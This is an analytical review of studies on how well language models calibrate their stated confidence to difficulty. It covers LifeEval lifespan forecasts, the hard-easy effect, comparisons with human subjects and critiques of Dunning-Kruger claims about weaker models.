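The seven weaker solvers were almost as confident on the puzzles as on the SAT questions, although they got far fewer of the puzzles right. They got 93% of the SAT questions right with a mean confidence of 80%, and 37% of the puzzles right with a mean confidence of 78%. Their success fell by 56 points and their confidence by less than 2, which gives a responsiveness of about 0.03, close to that of the imaginary speaker who always says 95%.

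One comparison favours the formal task. The four strong solvers did about equally well on both tests, but their confidence was 2 points too low on the puzzles and 11 points too low on the reading questions. This is thin evidence, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions to which every model gave a usable response, which left only 86 of the 230 puzzles. The comparison also measures only calibration. A model that expressed more confidence on all logic puzzles would get the same result, even if its confidence was no better at distinguishing the puzzles it had solved from those it hadn't.

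### How LifeEval works

LifeEval varies the difficulty while keeping the subject fixed, whereas comparing logic with reading changes both. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, for example that an American man has lived to at least 25. The model then guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The test had 808 questions, with 101 ages for each combination of sex and margin, and 751 remained after cleaning.

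Michael and colleagues calculated the real chance from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which give the probability that someone who reaches a certain age will die at that age. For each age within the margin, they multiplied two numbers:

chance of dying at that age = chance of surviving to it × death rate at it

They then added up the chances of death at each age that would make the guess right. Suppose a man has reached 97, and the death rates at 97, 98 and 99 are 30%, 35% and 40% (invented figures). A model guesses that he will die at 98, and the guess counts as right if it is within one year. His chance of dying is 0.30 at 97, 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245 at 98, and 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.182 at 99. The guess therefore has a 73% chance of being right, and a model with 90% confidence in it is overconfident by 17 points on this question.

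The experiments on exam questions, coding and conjectures lacked this advantage. An answer there is either right or wrong, so a researcher needs many of them to estimate a success rate. In LifeEval every single answer has a known probability. (The preregistered plan was to mark each guess as inside or outside the range. Michael and colleagues changed this later, but the change mainly removes noise and is unlikely to have created the results.)

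Difficulty is also known beforehand. For each question, Michael and colleagues calculated the chance that the best possible guess would succeed, and defined difficulty as 1 minus that chance. The best guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time. Ten of the 11 models succeeded between 53% and 55% of the time, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded 48% of the time. Since nearly all the models guessed about equally well, differences in skill can explain very little of the differences in their overconfidence.

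The life tables are an imperfect standard of truth because they apply the death rates of a single year, 2022, to a whole life. A model that allowed for improvements in medicine might reasonably estimate a higher age for a 25-year-old, and it would score lower as a result.

### Overconfident within a year, underconfident within twenty

With a margin of one year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and their chance of being right was 92.0%. They were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 11 on the easiest, which is the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues describe the finding as new for AI, but *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same pattern.

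Responsiveness follows from these two points:

*b* = (80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) = 0.56

When the real chance rose by 10 points, confidence rose by 5 to 6 points (a slope of 0.56). The constant *a* is 28.8%, so overconfidence turns into underconfidence at a real chance of 28.8 / (1 − 0.56), or about 66%. The line predicts a mean confidence of 59% over all the questions, compared with an actual mean of 61%, though a line through two points could still miss what happens between them.

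The average model therefore falls between Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained subjects (0.37) and their experts (0.60). This comparison is rough because their subjects chose between two answers and could not state a confidence below 50%.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Models vary very widely around the average. For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty, and they used its slope as the coefficient for the hard-easy effect. A coefficient of 0 means no effect, while 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all, so each point drop in the real chance of being right adds a point of overconfidence. As long as a model's guesses are near the best possible, its responsiveness is roughly 1 minus the coefficient.

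| Model | Marketed as | Hard-easy coefficient | Approximate responsiveness | Answers with strong signs of a memorised life table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 0.95 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 0.91 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.82 | 0.1% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 0.81 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 0.81 | 34.9% |
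| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0.40 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.22 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 0.13 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 0.06 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The coefficient averages 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance averages 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

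Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and hardly depended on whether its estimate had to be within one year or twenty years of the true lifespan. GPT-4o was overconfident by only 5 points overall, but its confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

Chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for reasoning models. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves an estimate by at most 2.5 points, so it cannot account for errors of 11 or 25 points.

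Reasoning may not explain the gap between the two groups, because they also differ in developer, size and age. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are a fairer comparison because they share a base model, and R1 did far better. The marketing labels are also an imperfect guide. On the LSAT puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well as the best reasoning models, while the two Claude Sonnet models solved fewer than half, only slightly more than the other chat models. The Claude models may have answered without their optional extended reasoning.

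### Memorised life tables

A model that remembers the life tables can recall the answer, or even calculate the probability. To see how often this happened, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested, check the written explanations for signs of specific table values. It found strong evidence in 22% of all responses, weak evidence in 27% and none in 51%.

Three of the models with the smallest hard-easy effects, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3, showed strong evidence of memorisation in at least half of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never did, and its effect was as small as GPT-o3's. When Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no evidence of memorisation, the average coefficients barely changed, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models.

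That check works well for the chat models and Claude, which each had hundreds of responses left. It is much weaker for the other three reasoning models, which had between 35 and 45 left, and GPT-o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. A model can also use a memorized table without mentioning it.

Memory and reasoning may be hard to separate for the DeepSeek pair. V3 presumably had the same chance as R1 to learn the tables, but only 0.7% of its answers showed strong evidence of using them. Perhaps a model that reasons at length is more likely to recall the relevant numbers. That would help someone asking about lifespans, but it would reflect knowledge of mortality, not self-knowledge. The correct confidence on LifeEval depends on how widely ages at death vary, so any two forecasters who make the same guess should state the same probability.

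### Random error

Psychologists have argued for decades about why people show the hard-easy effect. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, attribute such patterns partly to random error. In their model, a person has an accurate inner judgement but states it with some error. They reanalysed three earlier studies and found that the same data could show overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how they grouped the judgements.

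A small invented example shows why grouping matters. Half of a person's tasks have an 80% chance of success and half have a 40% chance. She judges each correctly, but her stated confidence is 20 points too high or too low at random. If a researcher groups her answers by stated confidence, she seems to exaggerate:

| Stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% |

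If the researcher groups them by the real chance instead, her mean confidence is 80% on the easier tasks and 40% on the harder ones, and the bias disappears.

LifeEval groups answers by their real difficulty, so errors that are too high as often as too low should cancel out, except near the ends of the confidence scale. Someone who means to say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but can easily be 20 points too low. Random error therefore lowers average confidence on very easy questions and raises it on very hard ones.

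Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, call this a scale-end effect. Most experiments with people use a scale from 50% to 100%, and on that scale Juslin and colleagues expect overconfidence to turn into underconfidence near the midpoint, 75%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's estimate of about 78% fits well. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, but the models' crossing point was about 66%. Random error alone would probably not put it that high, so something else must also raise the models' confidence.

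The averages can't show how much each contributes. Juslin and colleagues warn that on a full scale from 0 to 1, scale-end effects and a real overconfidence bias are "perfectly confounded". Michael and colleagues favour random error as an explanation for their results and describe confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. A simpler description for Claude Haiku 3 is that its confidence was almost unrelated to difficulty.

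### Doubts about the human evidence

Juslin and colleagues also question how much of the human hard-easy effect is real. They collected studies in which people chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions. In 95 sets of results, the experimenters selected the questions themselves or didn't describe a random method. In another 35, they drew the questions at random from a defined population, such as all German cities above a certain size. Mean confidence was 73% for both kinds of question. People got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and by 1 point on the random ones.

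One explanation for this apparent overconfidence is that experimenters like surprising questions. A rule of thumb such as "the city I have heard of is larger" works most of the time, and people's confidence roughly matches how often it works. If a test contains more exceptions to the rule than people usually meet, they look overconfident.

Their other criticism is that luck exaggerates the effect when the same answers measure both difficulty and overconfidence, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's early work. Juslin and colleagues corrected for this in 17 sets of results from their own laboratory by measuring difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. They also corrected for scale-end effects.

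Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of success, a responsiveness of 0.37. Afterwards it fell by 0.20 points, a responsiveness of 0.80, and the remaining effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Juslin and colleagues advise caution about the corrected estimate because each correction depends on its own assumptions. Harvey (1997) had already objected that some overconfidence remains even when experimenters choose their questions fairly, and that those who blame random error seem to be describing a different phenomenon.

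LifeEval escapes both parts of the critique that concern success rates. Michael and colleagues calculated the real chance of each guess, so luck cannot make a question look harder than it is. They covered every combination of age, sex and margin instead of picking surprising cases. The hard-easy effect in chat models is therefore not a product of noisy scoring or trick questions. (The overall figure of 7 points is less meaningful, because it depends on the mix of margins. With more questions at 20 years and fewer at one, the same models would have looked underconfident.)

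### Sensible caution

People might also produce the effect by reasoning well from poor information. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, start from someone who has just taken a quiz and doesn't know her score. She had some expectation beforehand, and now she has an impression of how it went. Since the impression may be wrong, the best estimate lies between the two:

estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × impression

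The less reliable the impression, the larger *w* should be. Her estimate will usually be too high if the quiz was unexpectedly hard and too low if it was unexpectedly easy, so she shows the hard-easy effect without making any mistake in reasoning.

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students, who took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and earned money for accurate estimates. These are the average scores, with the students' estimates from before they saw the answers:

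| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

The errors go in the predicted directions, but they are small. Responsiveness between the easy and hard quizzes is 0.88, far above the 0.37 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained subjects. The students estimated a whole score rather than the chance of a single answer, and someone who recognises almost nothing on a quiz has good evidence that her score will be low.

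Moore and Healy's equation has the same form as the line for responsiveness, with *b* equal to 1 − *w* and the crossing point equal to the prior expectation. On this reading, the average model in LifeEval behaved as if it had a prior expectation of a 66% chance of success on any question and gave that expectation a weight of 0.44.

This kind of caution makes sense for a person leaving an exam, but it is harder to defend in LifeEval, where the question states the margin. A forecaster could still be unsure how widely lifespans vary, but the models' answers don't look like any reasonable belief about that. A margin of one year covers three ages at death, and a margin of 20 years covers 41. On average, the models put 34.2% of deaths in the central three ages, about 11% per age, and 46.3% in the other 38, about 1% per age. In the life tables, the corresponding figures are about 3% and 2% per age.

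Those are averages over many ages and models, so no single model need have given exactly these numbers. Still, a forecaster who gave them would have to believe that a large share of people die within a year or so of a predictable age. It seems more likely that many models started from a confidence that sounded suitable and adjusted it a little for the margin. LifeEval cannot show whether this came from an implicit prior expectation or from a habit in how they use numbers.

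### When the question doesn't announce its difficulty

Lifespan questions are unusual because the model can see from the question how hard it is. Someone who asks for a bug fix doesn't say how likely it is to work, so the model has to recognise the difficulty before it can adjust its confidence. *LifeEval* might therefore make models look more responsive to difficulty than they are on ordinary work. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. The models recognised the very hardest tasks as hard, but on the rest their difficulty ratings barely followed their own success rates.

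People lower their estimates too little even when they know a task is getting harder. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), subjects estimated their chances of passing three levels of increasing difficulty. They underestimated themselves at the first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated themselves at the two harder ones. Their estimates fell from level to level, but by less than their success rate did. LifeEval shows the same general pattern, but in this study people were predicting their own performance.

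No people took LifeEval in Michael and colleagues' study, so the evidence that its results resemble human judgement comes from experiments with other questions and other scales. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and the chat models with the largest effects were among the oldest. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, April 2026) announced a study that will compare people and models directly by asking each for a full range of possible answers with probabilities attached.

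## Trivia, forecasts and science quizzes: people and models compared

Two studies from 2025 compare models with people, which LifeEval does not. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave people and chatbots the same five tasks (*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*). Xu, Wen and colleagues compared three models' estimates on science questions with those of Moore and Healy's students on trivia quizzes (*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*). Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies, so the results describe the chatbots of late 2023 to early 2025.

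### Five tasks for people and chatbots

| Task | People | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting American football results over ten weeks, 12 to 16 games a week | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, once a week |
| Predicting the winners of nine Academy Awards | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 15 runs each |
| Recognising 20 hand-drawn sketches | 164 | ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 30 runs each |
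| 22 trivia questions | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 runs each |
| 30 questions about life at an unnamed university | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 100 runs each |

In the drawing game, amateur artists had 20 seconds for each sketch, and people had 15 seconds to guess what it showed. The trivia questions asked whether a number was above or below a given value. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024 (69 did). The university questions had the same two-option form and used data that nobody could look up, such as the average grades of sports teams.

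The people and the models rated their confidence in each answer and estimated at the end how many they had got right. In the last three tasks, they also did a short practice round, in which they learned the right answers, and then predicted their score. They received no feedback during the main round.

### Estimates before and after the task

| Task and participant | Estimate before | Actual score | Estimate after |
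|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (of 20): people | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (of 22): people | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| University (of 30): people | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
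| Gemini | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

The drawing game shows the sharpest contrast. People and ChatGPT recognised about the same number of sketches and made nearly the same forecast. Afterwards, people lowered their estimate slightly, while ChatGPT raised its by almost three sketches. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch out of 20 on average, yet its estimate rose from 10 to more than 14. The practice round of five sketches should already have led it to lower its estimate, because at its main-round success rate it would have recognised about one sketch in every four such rounds.

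On the trivia questions, people's average estimate of their score moved further from their actual score afterwards, while both Claude models' estimates moved closer to theirs. Haiku's estimate also improved on the university questions. These results do not fully support the statement in Carnegie Mellon University's press release (Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*) that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

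In all three tasks, people's average estimate fell after the task, while every chatbot's except Haiku's rose. The fall made people's estimates more accurate for the sketches and the university questions, where they had started too high. Their trivia forecast was about right, so the fall left them underconfident, with an estimate below the 11 correct answers that pure guessing would give. Sonnet's trivia forecast was too low, so its rise made it more accurate. On the university questions, a similar rise took its estimate from slightly too low to slightly too high.

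Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the feeling of how easily an answer came, which chatbots probably lack. This would explain why people's estimates fell, since a hard task feels hard whether or not the forecast was too high. But a chatbot could have revised its estimate without that feeling, by adding up the confidence ratings it had just given for every answer, which were still in the conversation, to get an expected score.

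People's improvement on the sketches is also easy to overstate, because their average estimate fell by only a quarter of a sketch. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an early poster on the research by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, reported that the reduction in overconfidence wasn't statistically significant (p = .36). The article's better evidence of improvement is that the average distance between a person's estimate and their own score fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's grew from 1.47 to 3.67.

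These comparisons don't test whether people or models learn from their results, because nobody found out their main-round score. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with coding contracts, some models did lower their estimates when they were told the outcome of each attempt.

### What changed from task to task

Turning the final estimates and the scores into percentages makes the five tasks comparable:

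| Task | People: estimate / right | ChatGPT: estimate / right | Bard or Gemini: estimate / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 59% / 61% | 67% / 66% | 66% / 57% |
| Academy Awards | 48% / 41% | 65% / 58% | 68% / 68% |
| Sketches | 64% / 62% | 80% / 63% | 72% / 5% |
| Trivia | 44% / 52% | 78% / 63% | 75% / 45% |
| University | 56% / 52% | 76% / 54% | 67% / 56% |

Google's chatbots gave estimates between 66% and 75% every time, although their success rate ranged from 5% to 68%. They look perfectly calibrated on the Academy Awards and overconfident by 67 points on the sketches, and almost all of that difference comes from how well they did the task. They resemble the imaginary speaker who always says 95%, except that their usual figure was about 70%. (The comparison is loose, because the five tasks involved four versions of the software.)

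Discrimination also depended on the task, in much the same way for people and chatbots. On the sketches, AUROC was 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. On the university questions, all five values lay between 0.52 and 0.58. A likely reason is that the sketches contained more clues to whether an answer was right. Some sketches obviously look like an owl and others look like nothing in particular, but a question about the grades of two unnamed basketball teams contains few clues. Whether a result can be checked doesn't explain the difference, because every task had a definite right answer.

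On the sketches, Gemini ranked its guesses about as well as people did but overestimated its total by more than 13. Its AUROC, which measures this ranking, is based on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.62 to 0.85.

On trivia, ChatGPT (0.57), Gemini (0.62) and Sonnet (0.65) had higher AUROCs than people (0.50), while Haiku (0.48) did no better than people. The gap may partly reflect how little people knew, since they got just 52% of these two-option questions right. If most of their answers were guesses, no confidence rating could have separated the lucky ones from the unlucky ones. Sonnet got 73% right, so it had more knowledge for its confidence to reflect. But greater knowledge can't explain Gemini's higher AUROC, because Gemini got fewer questions right than people did.

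The choice of tasks limits what the study can show about exact fields. Cash said in *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, that chatbots would probably get simple facts and equations right every time and be suitably confident, so the researchers chose tasks with more room for error. They therefore left out the kind of question on which a model's self-prediction would look best, and included no arithmetic or code.

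People and chatbots can also be similar on average but make different mistakes. Cash and colleagues compared people's overconfidence on each sketch with ChatGPT's and found a correlation of .91. The correlations between people and the four chatbots ranged from .51 to .67 on the university questions but only from .01 to .11 on trivia, so the trivia questions that misled people were little more likely than others to mislead the chatbots.

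### Science questions at three levels

Xu and colleagues varied difficulty more systematically. They took high school and college questions in physics, chemistry and biology from MMLU, and expert-level questions from GPQA, whose writers held or were studying for doctorates. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o ten questions at a time, to match Moore and Healy's quizzes. In the version closest to those quizzes, the model answered all ten and estimated how many it had got right.

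GPT-4o estimated its success on high school biology at 99.7% and got 94.8% right. On expert chemistry, it estimated 69.4% and got 38.9% right. Its success therefore fell by 56 percentage points, while its estimate fell by 30. A line fitted to all nine combinations of subject and level gives a responsiveness of 0.51. Moore and Healy's students had a responsiveness of 0.88 between the easy and hard quizzes, and 0.92 between the easy and medium quizzes, which are closer to GPT-4o's range of scores.

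Claude 3 Sonnet's confidence changed even less with difficulty. If all its calibration errors in physics were overestimates, its confidence was about 99% on the high school questions, where it got 43% right, and about 89% on the expert questions, where it got 24% right.

GPT-4o showed only part of the human pattern. It was less overconfident on easy questions, but its average estimate was too high on all nine sets, whereas the students slightly underestimated themselves on easy quizzes.

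### Asking for the estimate without the answer

Xu and colleagues then showed the model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, and used a separate prompt to ask for the answers. With this method, which they call *answer-free confidence estimation*, the model estimates its score before answering instead of afterward, although it has seen the questions.

For GPT-4o on expert chemistry, the expected calibration error fell from 48.5 points to 16.1, but that comparison changes two things at once. The higher figure comes from asking one question at a time, with a confidence for each answer. The ten-question quiz separates the two changes:

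| How GPT-4o gave its confidence on expert chemistry | ECE | Right |
|---|---|---|
| One question at a time, with the answer | 48.5 points | 35.0% |
| Ten questions, with the answers | 30.6 points | 38.9% |
| Ten questions, without the answers | 16.1 points | 37.8% |

More than half of the improvement came from asking about ten questions together, and leaving out the answers accounts for the other 14.5 points. Averaged over all nine sets, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 23 points to 18 and then to 13. (Xu and colleagues claim a larger overall reduction for GPT-4o, apparently because they swapped its averages with Claude's.)

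With the change, GPT-4o's confidence stayed at 99% on high school biology but dropped from 69% to 51% on expert chemistry. Its responsiveness over the nine sets rose from 0.51 to 0.78, much closer to the students' figure.

The other two models' estimates improved on hard questions but got worse on easy ones. On college biology, where both got about 90% right, leaving out the answers raised ECE from 5.0 to 17.1 points for Llama and from 7.9 to 17.1 for Claude. Estimates can't go far above 90%, so most of that error must be underconfidence. Some of their improvement on the expert questions therefore came from lower estimates in general.

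GPT-4o could overshoot too. On 100 short factual questions from a set called SimpleQA, its mean confidence was 78% when it also gave the answers and 25% when it didn't, and it got 36% right both times. The error went from 42 points too high to 11 points too low. (Xu and colleagues list an ECE of 6 for the second case, which can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.)

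In both studies, most models were more confident after producing answers. This fits with *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, which found that models put more confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing facts dominates, so the model defaults to a typical confidence figure, but they did not test this.

### Experts, laymen and demographic groups

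Telling a model to play a role can also change its estimates. Xu and colleagues had the three models answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. All three gave high estimates as experts and low ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same in every role.

The two prompts asked about different things, so the apparent lack of a relation between the models' confidence and their ability is weak evidence about how they judge themselves. For the answers, the model was told that it *was* a layman. For the estimate, it was asked how many questions someone called A, a layman in the subject, could answer. A layman can reasonably be expected to do badly at college physics, but a model told to be a layman still has its knowledge of physics, so its own score is a poor guide to what A would get. The result shows that the models didn't act out the role when answering.

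A second experiment is closer to self-prediction, because both prompts addressed the model as "you" and gave it a race, a gender and an age group. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores in every role. They gave lower estimates when playing women than when playing men, and lower estimates when playing people under 25 or over 54 than when playing people aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The result for race is unclear, because Xu and colleagues call Asian roles more confident in their introduction but more underconfident in their results section.

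Accuracy again changed little, even though Llama and Claude gave different estimates for the same questions. The models may have been estimating how well the imaginary person would do. Either way, someone who read the estimates as information about the model would be misled by a detail unrelated to its ability.

Later studies suggest that giving a model a role sometimes changes its accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert roles usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in a role could lower it by almost 30 percentage points. A model might therefore be right to lower its confidence in such a role. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles changed style more reliably than ability, making answers longer, more technical and more cautious without a proportional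 gain in content. A role can therefore make a model's wording more cautious even if the model predicts a higher score for an expert, as in Xu and colleagues' first experiment.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Xu and colleagues' comparison with people is the weaker of the two because the people and the models answered different questions. Moore and Healy's quizzes covered films, music and sport as well as science, and their hard quizzes were far harder than the models' questions. Students averaged 0.7 out of ten on the hard quizzes, well below the 2.5 that guessing would give on four-option questions like the models'. People can easily recognise a score near zero, but poor performance is harder to notice on multiple-choice questions because there is always a plausible answer to pick.

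The students were paid for accuracy and also learned their real score after each quiz, while the models' prompts contained no earlier results. These differences may explain some of the gap in responsiveness. The gap was also much smaller when GPT-4o estimated its score without answering the questions. But the students' 0.88 comes from estimates they made after taking the quiz, so the figure for GPT-4o with the answers is the closer match in timing.

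Cash and colleagues avoided the problem of different questions. On the trivia questions, people and ChatGPT predicted their own scores about equally well. The typical person's forecast missed their score by 3.5 questions, and ChatGPT's typical miss was 3.4. People look far better when their forecasts are averaged, because some overestimated their scores and others underestimated them, and these errors cancelled out. People's average forecast was only 0.4 questions too low, while ChatGPT's was 3.3 too high.

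Measuring individual misses also has a drawback, because it rewards consistency. In nearly every run, Sonnet forecast about 19 right answers on the university questions and scored about 19, so its average miss was 1.1. It could do this without being able to tell which runs would go well. People's scores varied more, and their forecasts varied more still, which gave an average miss of 4.8 questions. If each person had forecast the group's average score, the average miss would have been about 2, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Most of the variation in people's forecasts was therefore error.

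The chatbots had smaller misses than people in 13 of the 24 comparisons that Cash and colleagues made, similar ones in four and larger ones in seven. The tests behind these counts overstate the certainty of the chatbots' averages because, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, a hundred runs of one chatbot resemble a hundred interviews with one person more than a sample of a hundred people. Cash and colleagues also point out that they compared average people with models good enough to reach the market.

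In more recent work, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked newer models to rate how much effort a task would take and how able they were to do it. In most settings, these ratings predicted failure at least as well as stated confidence did. Effort ratings worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence ratings worked best on tasks that depended on recalling facts. Models may therefore have some usable information about difficulty that a single question about confidence doesn't bring out.

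*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that current models can predict their own behaviour to some extent, but far from perfectly. It tests, in part, whether a model can tell if a change to its prompt would change its answer. In one example of failure, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both answered a question correctly. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten.

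## Weaker and stronger models: tests of a Dunning-Kruger pattern

In the Dunning-Kruger pattern, the weakest performers overestimate their performance the most. Comparing people with chatbots does not test for this pattern. To look for it in language models, researchers usually treat each model as one participant, give every model the same questions, and check whether the models with the lowest scores are the most overconfident. They often are, but this may be only because the models all state similar confidence and differ in accuracy.

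### Four models and 24,000 answers

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 1,500 questions from each of four sets: MMLU, ARC (science), TriviaQA (trivia), and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a short passage. The models could reason before giving an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

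| Model | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Overconfidence if it had always said 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +19 points | +14 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +11 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27 | +24 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72 | +72 |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had by far the lowest score and the highest overconfidence. Ghosh and Panday call this compelling evidence of a Dunning-Kruger-like pattern. But the pattern is clearer in the last column, which assumes every model is 95% confident in every answer, than in the real results.

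Kimi's HellaSwag score is also hard to believe. It got 6.6% right, or about 99 of 1,500 questions, when random guessing would have given about 375. A lack of knowledge can't explain a score that low, because a model would have to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently. The scoring program more likely failed to read most of Kimi's answers. Kimi's 3.9% on TriviaQA may have the same cause, although there is no guessing baseline to compare it with because the answers are free text.

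A fault of this kind creates the pattern by itself, because each right answer that the program marks wrong makes the model look both weaker and more overconfident. If Kimi really got 80% of the HellaSwag questions right (an invented figure), its overconfidence would be 12 points instead of 85.

Smaller scoring errors are common. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a program that treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Correcting such cases and a mistake in the answer key raised one model's measured accuracy by three points and another's by four. Strict matching may also have lowered the TriviaQA scores of the other three models in Ghosh and Panday's study, each of which was overconfident by about 40 points.

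Some of the confidence figures can't be right either. On a scale from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is largest when every value is either 0 or 100, and then it equals

√(mean × (100 − mean))

Ghosh and Panday report standard deviations of confidence that are impossible on a 0–100 scale. Claude Haiku 4.5's mean confidence is 86.0, which allows a standard deviation of at most 34.7, but they report 41.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean is 99.5, which allows at most 7.1, but they report 16.1. Either the calculation was wrong or it included values outside the scale. A single confidence misread as about 1,350 among Gemini's 6,000 responses would be enough to produce the reported 16.1.

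The error affects Ghosh and Panday's conclusions, because they cite the 41.0 as a sign that Haiku adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. Haiku's averages on the four sets suggest that it doesn't. Its confidence averaged 74% on HellaSwag, where it got 83% right, and 88% on TriviaQA, where it got 46% right.

Without Kimi, three models remain, and the one with the middle accuracy is the least overconfident. Even if overconfidence had fallen steadily as accuracy rose, three models would land in that order by chance one time in six. The study also doesn't show that weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, at .09. It was between .16 and .17 for the other three, though Kimi's figure means little if the program misread its answers.

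### Clinical questions

A larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, covers 12 models, the newest from 2024. None of its scores is as implausible as Kimi's. The six more accurate models averaged 68% accuracy and 70% confidence, while the six less accurate ones averaged 52% accuracy and 78% confidence. The first group was therefore overconfident by 2 points and the second by 26.

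The difference in accuracy accounts for about 16 of the 24 points between the groups, and the weaker models' higher confidence for the other 8. Pairs of models from the same developer show this most clearly:

| Model | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence when right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −11 points | 64.4% / 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33 | 81.6% / 82.9% |
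| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6 | 59.5% / 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +32 | 79.7% / 80.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 0 | 58.6% / 56.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +30 | 74.4% / 76.4% |

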